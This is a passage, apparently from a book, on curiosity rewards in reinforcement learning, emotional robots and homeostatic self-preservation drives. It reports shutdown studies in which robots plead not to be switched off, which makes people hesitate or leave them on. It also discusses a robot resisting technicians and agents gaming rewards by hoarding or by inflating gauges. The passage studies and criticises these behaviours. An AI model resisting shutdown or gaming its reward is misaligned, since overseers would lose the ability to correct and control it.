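Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, tried to remove chance from the prediction. Their method uses two networks. The first has random settings that never change, and it turns each screen *x* into an arbitrary list of numbers, *f*(*x*). The second produces its own list, *f̂*(*x*), and learns to match the first on the screens that the agent visits. The curiosity reward is the remaining difference:

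*r* = ‖*f̂*(*x*) − *f*(*x*)‖²

The same screen always gives the same *f*(*x*), so the right answer doesn't depend on chance. The second network's predictions become accurate on familiar screens but stay inaccurate on unfamiliar ones, so its error measures novelty.

The experimenters combined this reward with the game score in six Atari games where points are hard to find. They compared it with a reward for errors in predicting the next screen and with no curiosity reward.

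| Average score | Random network distillation | Next-screen errors | No curiosity | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 8,152 | 400 | 2,497 | 4,753 |
| Venture | 1,859 | 1,712 | 0 | 1,188 |
| Gravitar | 3,906 | 3,371 | 3,426 | 3,351 |
| Private Eye | 8,666 | 33 | 105 | 69,571 |
| Solaris | 3,282 | 3,246 | 3,387 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | −3 | 0 | 0 | 6,464 |

In Montezuma's Revenge, a player explores rooms full of traps and collects keys to open doors. To stop agents from memorising a fixed sequence of moves, the experimenters made the game sometimes repeat the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. This randomness had the same effect as a noisy television on the agent rewarded for errors in predicting the next screen. At the edge of a room, the agent could not predict whether its next step would take it through, so it went back and forth between two rooms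 and did worse than the agent with no curiosity.

Random network distillation avoided that trap, but it needed a lot of experience. Most runs used 1.97 billion frames, or about a year of continuous play at 60 frames per second. The method also did little for long-term planning. The first level of Montezuma's Revenge has four keys and six doors, and each key works only once. To save keys for the last two doors, a player has to leave two easy ones shut and give up the points for opening them. Those points are a deceptive reward in Oudeyer's sense, and the agent rarely stumbled on the solution.

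A television that keeps showing pictures the agent has never seen is still a problem for this method, because the second network will be inaccurate on them even though the right answers aren't random. OpenAI's claim that the method is "immune to the noisy-TV problem" is too strong.

A later test supports this doubt. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) used a simulated car that explores combinations of position and speed. In the noisy version, an extra action freezes the car and gives the agent random readings. The table shows the share of combinations that four of the seven methods visited.

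| Source of curiosity reward | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement in predictions | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement among several models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Errors in features like Pathak's | 90.9% | 12.8% |

The first row is Hou and colleagues' own method, Learning Progress Monitoring, which returns to Schmidhuber's idea of rewarding improvement. One network predicts what the agent will see next. A second learns how large the first network's errors were before its latest round of training. The reward is

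*r* = expected log error before the update − log error now

If the expected error for a new room falls from 0.04 to 0.01, the reward is the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.39. If the error for a noisy screen stays at 0.25, the reward is zero. The second network supplies an average because a single earlier version of the model might have been unusually accurate by luck, and comparing against it could give a negative reward even when the agent had learned something.

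The new method lost the least coverage when the noise came on. Its 6-point lead over disagreement among models is less certain, because its results varied by about 15 points over five runs. Without noise, four of the other six methods covered more ground, so the new method may be a poor choice for a robot in a quiet, predictable building. In Montezuma's Revenge, the new method began to score well within 20 million steps, compared with 50 million for random network distillation.

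Hou and colleagues still describe exploration around noisy televisions as an open problem. *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (2026) identifies a weakness in their approach. A network's error can stay level for a while, or even rise, while the network reorganises what it has learned, so a reward based on falling error would score the agent as if it had learned nothing or forgotten something. The paper proposes estimating progress from the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, instead of from its errors.

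Other researchers have kept prediction error as the reward and changed what the agent predicts. In *BYOL-Explore* (2022), the agent predicts features produced by an older copy of its own network. This agent outperformed both Pathak's method and random network distillation on the ten Atari games where exploration is hardest. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) points out that random network distillation depends on well-chosen starting values, and that its reward disappears as the second network learns to generalise. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) draws the target numbers from a normal distribution to make the reward more consistent.

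Language models can face the same shortage of rewards. A model rewarded only for correct answers to hard mathematics problems may learn nothing from hundreds of failed attempts. A designer could add a bonus for unusual attempts, but random text is also unusual, so the bonus could recreate the noisy-television problem. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) argues that language-model agents should investigate, and cites Schmidhuber's 1991 work. On Schmidhuber's account, an attempt would deserve a bonus only if it improved the model's later predictions.

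### Curiosity against fear

Curiosity can also draw an agent towards danger. Once the agent with random network distillation had collected the points it could reliably get in Montezuma's Revenge, it often jumped back and forth over a moving skull, stepped between laser gates, or got on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest that these moments stayed rewarding because they are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience. The same kind of reward can thus encourage both risk and survival, because narrow escapes are unfamiliar, while dying leads to a familiar restart.

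The designers had partly encouraged this boldness by letting curiosity rewards continue after a death, as in the large study. Agents trained this way explored more rooms. The designers compare the agent to a player who tries a difficult jump to reach a secret room. She might be too cautious to try if losing meant never seeing anything new again, but in a video game she can simply start over. A real robot may not get a second attempt, so its designers have a stronger reason to combine curiosity with fear.

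*“Feariosity”-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Efficient Autonomous End-to-End Navigation* (Hu, Mo and colleagues, 2025) combines curiosity with fear in ground vehicles. The method encourages a vehicle to explore unknown areas, but it also evaluates possible hazards and places safety constraints on the policy. A constraint can lead to a different choice than simply adding curiosity and fear together.

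| Route | Novelty | Danger | Novelty − danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar road | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| New path | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Edge of a quarry | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

If the vehicle adds the two signals, it drives along the edge of the quarry. If it first rules out every route with a danger above 0.2, it takes the new path. The sum has the same weakness as Fisher's weighted costs.

Hu and colleagues' system also rates each stored experience by how threatening and how unfamiliar it was, and uses these ratings to decide how often to train the vehicle on it. Suppose the vehicle has stored 1,000 moments, of which 10 were near-collisions. A random sample of 100 will contain one near-collision on average. If each near-collision is ten times as likely to be chosen as any other moment, the sample will contain about nine. Intrinsic fear uses a similar correction, but only for danger.

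Hu and colleagues tested the method in simulation and in the real world. They report that the vehicle learned from less data and performed better by the end of training. In use, it completed more of its trips, drove more efficiently and coped better with changes. The real-world trials make this stronger evidence than that for most fear signals, which comes from simulations. Hu and colleagues credit the imitation of biological mechanisms, but part of the benefit could come from better selection of training examples, which would help regardless of what the designers called the ratings.

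Curiosity can also correct a fear that has outlasted its cause. A robot might assign a penalty of 9 to a corridor that has since become safe, and a penalty of 3 to the detour. A simple curiosity reward depends on the number of earlier visits, *n*, for example 8/√*n*. If the robot has used the corridor once and the detour 100 times, the corridor's reward is 8 and the detour's is 0.8. Subtracting these rewards from the penalties leaves 1 for the corridor and 2.2 for the detour, so the robot tries the corridor.

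If the corridor is safe, the visit lowers the corridor's estimated penalty from 9 to 5. The bonus falls to 8/√2, or about 5.7, which is still more than the penalty, so the robot comes back and keeps learning. If the corridor is still dangerous, the estimate stays at 9, and subtracting the lower bonus leaves a net penalty of about 3.3. The robot returns to the detour and stays there, because the detour's penalty can never exceed 3.

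A strict limit on danger would prevent this correction. If the robot refused every route with an estimated penalty above 5, no curiosity bonus could get it into the corridor, and it would never learn that the danger had gone. A designer could apply the limit only to dangers that might destroy the robot or hurt someone, and have the robot weigh curiosity against fear for smaller ones.

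## Robots that show emotion: Kismet and the robot that asked not to be switched off

A fear or curiosity signal normally stays inside the machine. A passer-by who sees a delivery robot slow down can't tell whether it has detected a hazard or is low on power. Some designers make the robot's state visible so that people know what it needs and can help.

### Kismet

In the late 1990s at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Cynthia Breazeal built Kismet, a robot head with large eyes and movable eyebrows, ears and lips. Kismet babbled instead of speaking, but it could respond through its posture, tone of voice and facial expression. *Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (Lim and Yalçin, 2026), a review of empathy in machines, calls Kismet the "canonical emotion-aware system" in robotics.

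Kismet has three drives. The social drive is a need for contact with people, and the stimulation drive is a need for things to look at and play with, such as toys. The fatigue drive builds up while the robot is awake and eventually makes it sleep, which brings the other drives back to normal.

Each of Kismet's drives should stay within a middle range. Kismet can have too much company as well as too little, whereas a vacuum cleaner's battery causes trouble only when it is too low. Suppose the social drive runs from −10 to 10 and should stay between −3 and 3. It rises by 1 for each minute alone and falls by 2 for each minute with a person. After five minutes alone, it goes from 0 to 5, and Kismet looks for someone to engage with. One minute of company brings it back to 3. If the person stays for four minutes in total, it reaches −3, and after that Kismet tries to avoid contact.

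Kismet's drives influence its emotions, as do the things it sees and hears. According to *Real-time Emotion Appraisal with Circumplex Model for Human-Robot Interaction* (Paplu, Mishra and Berns, 2022), a strong enough event receives three values: arousal (how exciting it is), valence (how pleasant it is) and stance (in Kismet, how open the robot is to being approached). Together these values select an emotion, which selects a behaviour, which moves the motors. The emotion shown on Kismet's face therefore also controls what the robot does.

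If a visitor leans in until her face almost touches Kismet's, the robot's cameras can't see her properly. Kismet pulls its head back, but the head sits on a fixed base, so this adds only a little distance. Most of the extra space comes from the visitor, who takes the movement as a request for space and steps away, so the cameras can see her again. The display works only if she understands it and cooperates.

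### ROBIN's "self preservation" motive

Paplu and colleagues built a similar reaction into ROBIN, a life-sized humanoid with a projected face. ROBIN has a ranked list of motives, and an active motive suppresses those below it. "Obey Humans" comes first, ahead of "Self Preservation"; Asimov's laws also put obedience above self-protection. A group of social motives comes next, followed by "Self Entertainment", which makes the robot sing or act when nobody is around.

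The self-preservation motive becomes active when a person comes too close. The robot then keeps trying to draw attention to the threat until the person moves to a safe distance, which satisfies the motive.

ROBIN chooses its emotion from two numbers between −1 and 1, valence and arousal. Valence depends on how well the active motive is satisfied, and arousal depends on what the person is doing and how near they are. If a one-handed wave has a strength of 0.4, it produces an arousal of 0.1 from across a hall, 0.4 at normal talking distance and 0.7 at the distance friends keep. Any closer, arousal is 1 regardless of the wave.

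The robot plots valence on the horizontal axis of a circle and arousal on the vertical axis. Each of 28 emotions occupies a slice of the circle, with "happy" near 8 degrees and "afraid" near 116. An arousal of 1 and a valence of −0.5 give an angle of about 117 degrees, so the robot's emotion is "afraid."

Under the printed rule, arousal drops by 0.25 whenever the overall strength of what the robot perceives doesn't change from one step to the next. At the closest distance that strength is always 1, so, oddly, arousal keeps dropping for as long as the person stays there. The table shows what happens if valence remains at −0.5.

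| Steps since arousal peaked | Arousal | Angle | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 117° | Afraid |
| 2 | 0.5 | 135° | Distressed |
| 4 | 0 | 180° | Miserable |
| 6 | −0.5 | 225° | Depressed |
| 8 | −1 | 243° | Bored |

Getting used to a repeated wave makes sense, but here the robot would get used to a threat that is still present. Its face would then show boredom while its self-preservation motive was still active, so the person would have less reason to step back.

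Sixteen students and employees tried ROBIN and answered a questionnaire. About 67 per cent found its changes of emotion realistic, while a third thought its speech, gestures and facial expressions were badly synchronised. Before they answered, the participants could watch a recording of the robot's screen, which named its current emotion, so they didn't have to recognise it from the robot alone. Paplu and colleagues describe in detail only how ROBIN greeted people and noticed when they stopped paying attention. They give no figure for how often people stepped back when the self-preservation motive was active.

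### The cat robot and the dial

A visitor loses nothing by stepping back from Kismet, but a person who wants to switch a robot off has to give up that wish if they yield to its display of self-preservation. In *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!*, Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues (2007) studied this situation with the iCat, a 38-centimetre robot with a cat's face. The title comes from the song that the computer HAL sings in *2001: A Space Odyssey* while an astronaut disconnects it.

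Each participant spent eight minutes playing Mastermind, a game of guessing a hidden colour code, with the iCat as a partner. The experimenters varied whether the robot made good or poor suggestions, and whether it was agreeable, politely asking if it could make a suggestion, or disagreeable, insisting that it was its turn.

The instructions warned participants that switching the robot off would erase its memory and personality forever. After the game, an experimenter told them over a walkie-talkie to switch the robot off, and it immediately began to plead with them. They had to turn a dial to switch it off. The robot's speech slowed as they turned the dial and sped up again if they turned it back.

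The experimenters recruited 49 people but excluded 11, mostly because a software fault had given the first seven the same puzzle several times. The other 38 all switched the robot off. The table shows the average time from the instruction until the dial reached "off".

| | Disagreeable | Agreeable |
|---|---|---|
| Poor suggestions | 11.8 seconds | 17.7 seconds |
| Good suggestions | 15.3 seconds | 34.5 seconds |

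Turning the dial took less than two seconds on average, so people spent most of the time listening, talking and deciding. Bartneck told KAZU (2013), an American radio station, that people started to argue with the robot. He said they apologised and told it they had to switch it off, but then still didn't do it.

The robot begged in all four groups, so the study can't show how long people would have taken with a silent robot, although it is often remembered as evidence of what begging does. The differences between the groups come from how helpful and agreeable the robot was. They are uncertain because only eight people played with the robot that was both, and their times varied widely. Bartneck and colleagues advise "great care" with the results.

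The experimenters concluded that people see an intelligent, agreeable robot as more alive. In an email to Popular Science for *Humans have a hard time ‘killing’ robots*, Bartneck said that people hesitate especially when the robot would lose its memory or personality. But people might also hesitate to permanently delete a useful program that they don't think of as alive. The experimenters could have separated the two explanations by telling some participants that the robot would keep its memory.

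Popular Science also reports that an observing scientist forced the participants to switch the robot off. But according to the 2007 paper, the experimenter gave the instruction from another room and did not press anyone who hesitated.

### The robot that said it was scared

Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot’s social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching*, compared a robot that objected to being switched off with one that stayed silent. They tested 89 people at a German university and excluded four because of technical problems. Nearly all of the remaining 85 were students.

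The robot was a Nao, a small humanoid. Each participant spent about ten minutes with it, planning a week of activities and then answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. With half of the participants, the robot was sociable, making jokes and claiming to have once eaten a pizza as big as itself. With the others, it was purely functional and only confirmed each answer.

A voice from a loudspeaker then told the participants they could switch the robot off if they wanted to. For half of each group, the robot responded, "No! Please do not switch me off!" and added that it was scared of staying in the dark.

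| | Robot objected | Robot stayed silent |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 43 | 42 |
| Left the robot on | 13 (30%) | 1 (2%) |
| Average hesitation after a sociable conversation | 6.2 seconds | 5.1 seconds |
| Average hesitation after a functional conversation | 14.4 seconds | 4.3 seconds |

The hesitation times cover only people who tried to switch the robot off, and timing started after the robot finished speaking. They therefore can't be compared directly with Bartneck's, which include the time people spent listening to the iCat.

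The plea clearly affected whether people left the robot on. The style of the conversation had no significant effect on that decision, and people hesitated longest after the functional conversation. Horstmann and colleagues had expected a sociable robot to be harder to switch off and to make people hesitate longer. They suggest that people had come to see the functional robot as a tool, so its sudden outburst confused them. A few people probably account for much of the longer hesitation, since the times in that group had a standard deviation of 15.4 seconds, which is larger than the average.

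The 14 people who left the robot on explained why, and some gave more than one reason.

| Reason | People |
|---|---|
| They felt sorry for the robot | 8 |
| They did not want to act against its will | 6 |
| They had a free choice | 3 |
| They wondered whether the conversation would continue | 2 |
| They were afraid of doing something wrong | 2 |
| The objection surprised them | 1 |

So most of them responded to the robot much as they would to a frightened person. A 21-year-old man wrote that a good person wouldn't want to make anyone or anything feel fear. Curiosity also played a part and may explain some of the hesitation. People who were enthusiastic about technology waited longer when the robot objected, perhaps to see what it would do next. Those with strongly negative attitudes towards robots took about as long whether it objected or not.

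Nobody in Bartneck's study refused to switch off the iCat, although it also pleaded and stood to lose its memory forever. One likely reason is that the experimenter had told participants to switch it off, whereas Horstmann's participants were only told that they could. Horstmann and colleagues describe other experiments in which people followed instructions despite their discomfort. When Bartneck and others repeated Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment with a robot as the victim, every participant gave it the maximum shock of 450 volts, even though they showed compassion for it. In the version with a human victim, 40 per cent gave the maximum shock. The iCat and the Nao differed in many other ways, so a proper test would use one robot and vary only the instruction.

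An operator with clear orders to shut down a robot may therefore take longer if it pleads, but will probably still do it. The plea has more influence when the person next to the robot makes the decision, as is usually the case at home.

### Showing an emotion and being controlled by one

In both studies, an experimenter in another room controlled the robot and made it speak its lines, so neither the iCat nor the Nao was trying to stay on. The Nao had no internal signal that rose at the prospect of being switched off and no plan to prevent it. If a participant had reached for the button, nothing in the robot would have made it move away. A display of self-preservation can therefore delay or prevent a shutdown even when the robot has no drive to preserve itself.

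A robot can also have an emotion signal that affects its behavior without displaying it. Gadanho and Hallam's simulated robot had a fear signal that rose after collisions and influenced what it learned, but it had no face, so an observer would have seen only a small robot driving around a maze. Kismet's emotion signals both influence its behavior and show on its face.

| Robot | What people notice | What causes it | Does a self-protective state guide the robot? |
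|---|---|---|---|
| Gadanho and Hallam's robot | Almost nothing | Collisions and other bodily signals | Yes |
| Kismet | It pulls its head back | A person too close to its cameras | Yes |
| Nao | It begs to stay on | An experimenter plays a recorded line | No |

This difference matters to anyone who wants to make a robot easier to switch off. A designer can remove the Nao's plea by deleting a line from its script, and the robot will otherwise behave as before. If a fear signal controls a robot's behavior, removing its frightened face would leave the avoidance in place and make it harder to notice.

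### Digit 5

People can also see fear in a robot that was not meant to show it. In September 2026, the American company Agility Robotics presented Digit 5, the next generation of its general-purpose humanoid for warehouses and factories (*Agility Unveils Digit 5 Humanoid Robot Built for Cooperatively Safe Work*, 2026). In a promotional video, a person comes round a corner and the robot sinks to its knees. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, writes that it "cowers in apparent fear".

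The company describes a system that protects people. Tangermann quotes its statement that sensors and algorithms "continuously monitor for people" so the robot can avoid them, stop or sit down. According to techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage*, a separate safety controller triggers these responses when someone gets too close. Türkiye Gazetesi's *İnsan yaklaşınca irkilen robot tanıtıldı* calls the movement a programmed safety reaction in which the robot first slows down and then, if the person keeps coming, stops, sits or switches off its motors.

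ROBIN and Digit 5 both react when a person comes too close, ROBIN to protect itself and Digit 5 to protect the person. Digit 5 weighs 129 kilograms and can lift 23, so it could badly hurt someone by falling or swinging a load. Sitting down brings its weight closer to the ground before it can fall. It would be a poor defence against an attacker, because a seated robot with its motors off can't get away.

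The system exists partly for commercial reasons. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that earlier Digits had to work behind physical barriers. Daniel Diez, Agility's chief business officer, complains that a warehouse can't put a 10-by-20 enclosure around each of 150 robots. If he means feet, the enclosures would take up 30,000 square feet (about 2,800 square metres).

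Earlier Digits also had fewer built-in protections. Agility Robotics recalls in *Built for the Real World* that its third-generation robot had only a remote emergency stop for this kind of safety, so a person had to notice the danger and press a button. Digit 5 is supposed to react on its own.

Without barriers, the robot loses some working time instead. If people pass close by 60 times in a shift and each pass stops the robot for 20 seconds, it loses 20 minutes. The company hasn't yet shown how well the system works in ordinary use, and early access starts in the first half of 2027. Claims Journal notes that humanoids with legs are less predictable near people than similar machines on wheels.

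Digit 5 also uses lights and sounds to warn people that it is about to move, and these don't suggest that the robot feels anything. The kneeling is more ambiguous. A worker who thinks the robot is frightened might come closer to reassure it, which would keep it from getting up. A worker who finds it funny might make it kneel on purpose. Teaching workers that the robot gets back to work once people move away could prevent both.

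### The case for and against such displays

The main argument for expressive robots is that people understand them quickly and like them. Lim and Yalçin describe a talking on-screen character, the Sensitive Artificial Listener, that users found more engaging and appropriate than versions with expressionless faces and voices. In another study, people strongly preferred an empathic virtual health counsellor to a neutral one or a text interface. Expression can also seem out of place. Players of a game against a character called MAX thought it strange when MAX cheered at their victories, though a version without emotion irritated them most.

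This evidence mostly concerns software characters that respond to the user's feelings, so it only indirectly supports building a robot that displays fear for itself. The better argument for such a robot is practical, because a person who notices that it needs help can move it, charge it or give it space before anything breaks. A display of distress may also discourage mistreatment. Horstmann and colleagues mention a robot, Sparky, that people felt compassion for when it showed sadness, nervousness or fear.

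Emotional displays can be less informative than plain ones. Lim and Yalçin imagine a vacuum cleaner with a central unit that judges its bodily states, modelled on the insula, a brain region involved in feelings. The unit would register both a low battery and getting stuck as distress, and turn on the same red light for each. Two labelled lights would be more helpful, because the owner would know whether to carry the cleaner to its dock or pull it out from under the sofa.

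Some also object that robots' displays of emotion are dishonest. Lim and Yalçin note that people can regard false displays of emotion as manipulative, and that the theorist Sherry Turkle strongly opposes machines that put up an emotional façade. The Nao's plea is a clear example, because eight people felt sorry for the robot although it had no fear of the dark. A company could exploit such sympathy by making a companion robot beg its owner not to cancel a subscription.

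Giving a robot real emotions would answer the charge of dishonesty but raise two worse problems, which Lim and Yalçin also describe. A robot that could feel distress might suffer, and it would have a reason to remove the causes of its distress, which might include people.

The displays also make robots less safe. In Horstmann's experiment, people who switched off the objecting robot hesitated for 10 seconds on average, compared with 4.7 for the silent one. A machine moving at one metre per second would travel more than five metres in the extra time. The participants had no reason to hurry, though, and someone who saw a robot crushing a colleague's hand would probably ignore its pleas. The risk is greater when the danger is unclear. If a home robot starts to behave slightly oddly, its owner may not be sure that anything is wrong, and a frightened voice could be enough to make them wait.

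Designers can keep most of the benefit and avoid this drawback by having the robot state only facts when someone is about to switch it off. If a care robot warns "I am holding a patient," the person has a good reason to wait a moment and can check whether the warning is true, which they could not do if the robot said "I am scared."

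## Vulnerable robots: the proposal to build empathy on self-preservation

Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio, neuroscientists at the University of Southern California, want to build robots that really can be harmed, unlike the Nao that people felt sorry for and left switched on. They think such robots would behave more intelligently and that, with one further step, the robots would treat harm to people as harm to themselves. This is the most ambitious case for a self-preservation drive, because the drive would be the basis for protecting people as well as the robot.

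### Man and Damasio's argument

Researchers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. Man and Damasio, in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, object that this leaves out "whose goals?" Their argument has five steps:

1. In a changing and unpredictable world, an intelligent agent should have its own overall goal of keeping itself going.
2. Living things do this through homeostasis. In creatures with minds, feelings express how well the body is doing and guide behaviour.
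3. A robot that people keep powered, cool and repaired has no use for such signals. It needs a body that can come to harm and sensors that detect the harm.
4. The robot must also learn how events around it affect its internal state, so that it can judge a situation by what it would do to its body.
5. A robot like this would have a motive of its own and would cope better with situations that its designers did not foresee.

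For the third step, Man and Damasio rely on soft robotics. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* points out that a paper cut doesn't threaten a metal arm, but a soft robot with built-in sensors could detect a cut that endangers the parts underneath and start a repair. For the fourth step, they rely on neural networks, which can already learn how lip movements correspond to speech sounds. In the same way, a robot might learn that moisture rises inside its casing after the sky darkens, and take shelter without a programmed rule about rain.

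The first step is most convincing for a machine that works alone, like Toda's imagined miner on a distant planet. A factory arm has technicians to look after it, and its owner can supply its goals. Man and Damasio add that advanced human thought grew out of abilities that first evolved to keep the body's internal state stable, so a robot's concern for its own survival might lead it to general intelligence. At most, this shows one way to reach general intelligence, and language models have since learned to handle a very wide range of tasks without a body to look after.

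The argument does not depend on whether the robot has real feelings. In a passage quoted by Nerdist, Man and Damasio write that robots might benefit just from acting as if they had feelings, and that the result would be "expanded intelligence and better-behaved autonomy". But they also want to use these machines to investigate consciousness, which brings their proposal much closer to the research Metzinger wants to ban than a pain circuit is.

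The fifth step is a risk as well as a benefit. Man and Damasio expect that a robot's "basic goals and values would be organically discovered" instead of designed. A robot that can discover shelter on its own could also discover that a locked door keeps out the technician who takes it apart.

### From vulnerability to empathy

Man and Damasio recognise that stories about robots often end badly for the robots' makers, but argue that a feeling robot would not be dangerous if it also had access to the feelings of others. They propose two rules, "Feel good" and "Feel empathy". The link between the robot's feelings and other people's has to be obligatory, so that the robot cannot ignore somebody's pain when this suits it. Science News calls this "a bit optimistic".

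In 2023, Leonardo Christov-Moore and colleagues, including Man and Damasio, developed the second rule. Most work on artificial empathy teaches machines to recognise emotions or to respond with suitable words and expressions. Christov-Moore and colleagues argue that this produces sociopathic behaviour, because a sociopath can also recognise suffering and know what to say without being troubled by it. They conclude that a safe machine must itself be vulnerable and be affected by what happens to others.

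In *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, Crable gives the example of a program that schedules operations and starts to put patients with better insurance ahead of sicker ones. It could do this while sending every patient a sympathetic message. Damasio says an empathic machine must instead behave "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself".

The comparison with sociopaths also counts against the proposal. Human sociopaths have little empathy even though they are vulnerable. Their bodies can be hurt, and Crable notes that they at least fear consequences for themselves. *“All AIs are Psychopaths”?*, a philosophical study of the analogy, discusses intact instrumental rationality like that of the self-interested agent in economics. If designers gave a machine with this kind of rationality a survival drive but no link to people's welfare, it would resemble a human sociopath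 more than it does now.

Psychological tests of chatbots do not settle the matter either. Roshni Lulla, a doctoral student at Damasio's university, found that chatbots took on psychopathic, narcissistic or manipulative personas with little prompting. When she prompted them to be very caring, they became "kind of neutral". This suggests chatbots imitate some characters more readily than others. To show that their lack of vulnerability is the cause, researchers would have to compare two similar systems, only one of which had a state of its own to protect.

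Crable also describes a version of the 2019 proposal in which software treats certain variables as its "health", which undesirable actions disrupt and good actions stabilise. If the designers decide which actions have which effect, "health" is just a score for good behaviour, and the software learns nothing about harms they forgot to list. A body that can be physically damaged avoids this problem, but it only registers damage to itself.

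### Reward as a return to the set point

To build such a drive, an engineer has to turn a bodily need into a reward. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, worked out how to do this in a theory of animal behaviour that designers of artificial agents have since adopted. Like the drive in Moerland and colleagues' survey, theirs combines the gaps between internal quantities and their set points, but with exponents instead of weights:

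*D* = (Σ |*h*\* − *h*|ⁿ)^(1/*m*)

The exponents *n* and *m* control how steeply the drive grows with the gap. The reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

*r* = *D* before − *D* after

For a single quantity with *n* = *m* = 1, the drive equals the size of the gap. The table compares the reward for gaining 20 units of energy when the set point is 100 with an ordinary reward of 1 per unit.

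| Energy before | Energy after | Gap before | Gap after | Homeostatic reward | "More is better" reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 80 | 40 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 90 | 110 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| 95 | 115 | 5 | 15 | −10 | 20 |
| 100 | 120 | 0 | 20 | −20 | 20 |

An agent with the ordinary reward always gains by taking more. An agent with the homeostatic reward does best to stop at 100.

The difference also affects cheating. Suppose a vacuum cleaner earns 1 point per gram of dust it collects, and later rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step. If it tips 20 grams out of its bin and cleans them up on the next step, it gains 0.9 × 20 = 18 points, and it can repeat this indefinitely. Now suppose its reward is the reduction in dust on the floor, with a set point of zero. It loses 20 points when it tips out the dust and gains 18 when it cleans it up, a net loss of 2 points each time.

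More generally, adding up the discounted homeostatic rewards over an unlimited number of steps gives

total reward = *D*₀ − (1 − γ)(*D*₁ + γ*D*₂ + γ²*D*₃ + …)

where *D*₀ is the drive at the start. The drive can't be negative, so the total can never exceed *D*₀. The reward is bounded in this sense, whereas an agent that earns points per gram can keep adding to its total. The formula also shows, in discrete steps, a result that Keramati and Gutkin prove: an agent that maximises its discounted reward also minimises its discounted distance from the set point.

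This only works if the agent discounts later rewards. Suppose one robot's gap goes from 40 to 20 to 0, while another's goes from 40 to 80 to 0. Without discounting, the first earns 20 + 20 = 40 and the second earns −40 + 80 = 40, although the second may have come close to destroying itself. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the first robot earns 38 for its safer path and the second earns 32.

The exponents make the drive behave more like an animal's. Keramati and Gutkin recommend *n* > *m* > 1. With *n* = 4 and *m* = 2, the drive for a single need is the square of the gap. A meal that cuts a hunger gap from 40 to 20 earns a reward of 1,600 − 400 = 1,200, while a meal that cuts it from 20 to 0 earns only 400, so food is more rewarding to a hungrier agent. If an agent with a hunger gap of 20 also has a thirst gap of 40, the meal that closes the hunger gap earns only about 49, which gives the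 agent a strong reason to drink first. The exponents also make large gaps much worse than small ones. Ten steps spent 2 units from the set point contribute 40 to the total drive, while one step spent 20 units away contributes 400. The agent therefore avoids gambles that might take it far from the set point.

An agent with this reward can act before it is in trouble. Keramati and Gutkin describe an experiment in which animals received a signal each day before an injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days, the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. When the signal came without the ethanol on the ninth day, the animals' temperature rose above normal, because they had learned to compensate in advance. Simulated agents learned the same response. A robot might likewise learn to charge before a long journey.

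Under the theory, an agent can also learn about danger without a disaster. In a simulation, an agent started 30 units from its set point and could move one unit closer or further away at each step. A new agent moves at random, so it is unlikely to go far in one direction before it turns back, and it remembers the small punishment that follows each step in the wrong direction. In a million trials, one agent never got more than 40 units from the set point. Among 100,000 agents that each ran for 1,500 trials, the largest distance was 61. This works for batteries and temperatures, which usually change gradually, but not at the top of a staircase, where the first bad step may destroy the robot.

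One important weakness of the proposal is that a bounded target does not guarantee bounded behaviour. A robot at 100 per cent charge gains nothing from more charge today, but suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of a power cut that would leave it 50 percentage points short of full charge. A spare battery reduces the expected shortfall by up to 0.5 points, and a second spare helps in case the first fails. Each extra spare adds less than the last but still adds something, so the robot has a reason to keep hoarding them. To prevent this, designers have to penalise the precautions or limit how far ahead the robot plans.

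The second weakness is that the robot may misjudge its own state. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that animals estimate the value of food and water from taste and smell, before the body has absorbed anything. In one experiment, thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth but not one that delivered it straight to the stomach, although both relieved thirst. On the same theory, animals are attracted to saccharin because its taste makes them overestimate how much it will nourish them. A robot that calculates its reward from a battery gauge could similarly learn to do whatever raises the reading, including things that don't charge the battery.

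Later designs extend the idea. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) gives each internal variable a preferred range with soft edges, so small deviations carry little penalty. The variables include motor heat and strain, as well as the agent's uncertainty. *Emotion-Inspired Learning Signals (EILS)* (2025) applies homeostasis to learning. The agent has a "stress" value, and its deficit is half the squared distance from the set point. If the set point is 0.3 and stress is 0.7, the deficit is 0.08. The agent then learns faster, which should correct the mistakes that caused the stress. This may be useful engineering, but the agent lacks what Man and Damasio consider essential, a body it could lose.

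### Agents that share food

Man and Naoto Yoshida of Kyoto University tested whether self-preservation can lead to helping. Their paper, *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (Yoshida and Man, 2024), models its first experiment on capuchin monkeys, which sometimes share food through a mesh with a neighbour that has none. One simulated agent, the Possessor, has food, and the other, the Partner, can only wait.

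Each agent's energy is either high or low. High energy has a 10 per cent chance of dropping at each step, and low energy stays low until the agent gets food. At each step the Possessor either eats or passes food to the Partner. The run ends if either agent stays low for ten steps in a row. Yoshida and Man set the drive at about 0.05 for high energy and 3.00 for low energy, and compared four versions of the Possessor.

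| Version | Sees the Partner's energy | Partner's drive enters its own | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | Rarely passes food |
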